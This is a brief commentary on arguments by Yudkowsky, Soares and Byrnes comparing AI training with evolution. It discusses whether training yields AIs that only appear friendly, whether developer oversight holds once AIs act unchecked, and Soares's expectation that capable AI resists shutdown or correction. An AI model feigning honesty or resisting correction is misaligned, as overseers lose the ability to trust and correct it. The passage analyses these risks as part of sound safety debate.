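Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that the difference makes honesty less likely in AIs. Genes had to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, so making people genuinely friendly may have been simpler than encoding all the ways to appear friendly. An AI has room for far more patterns of conversation, so training may not favour the simpler solution. This argument is plausible but speculative, since nobody has established why human friendship evolved.

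Closer supervision is the strongest reason to expect AI to turn out differently from humans. Byrnes notes that Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can inspect their systems and intervene as they run. He doubts that this oversight will be enough once AIs pursue new ideas without people checking each step. Soares expects a capable AI to resist being shut down or corrected. Human evolution provides little evidence about that danger, because natural selection continues whether or not people cooperate, while developers can correct an AI only as long as they control it.
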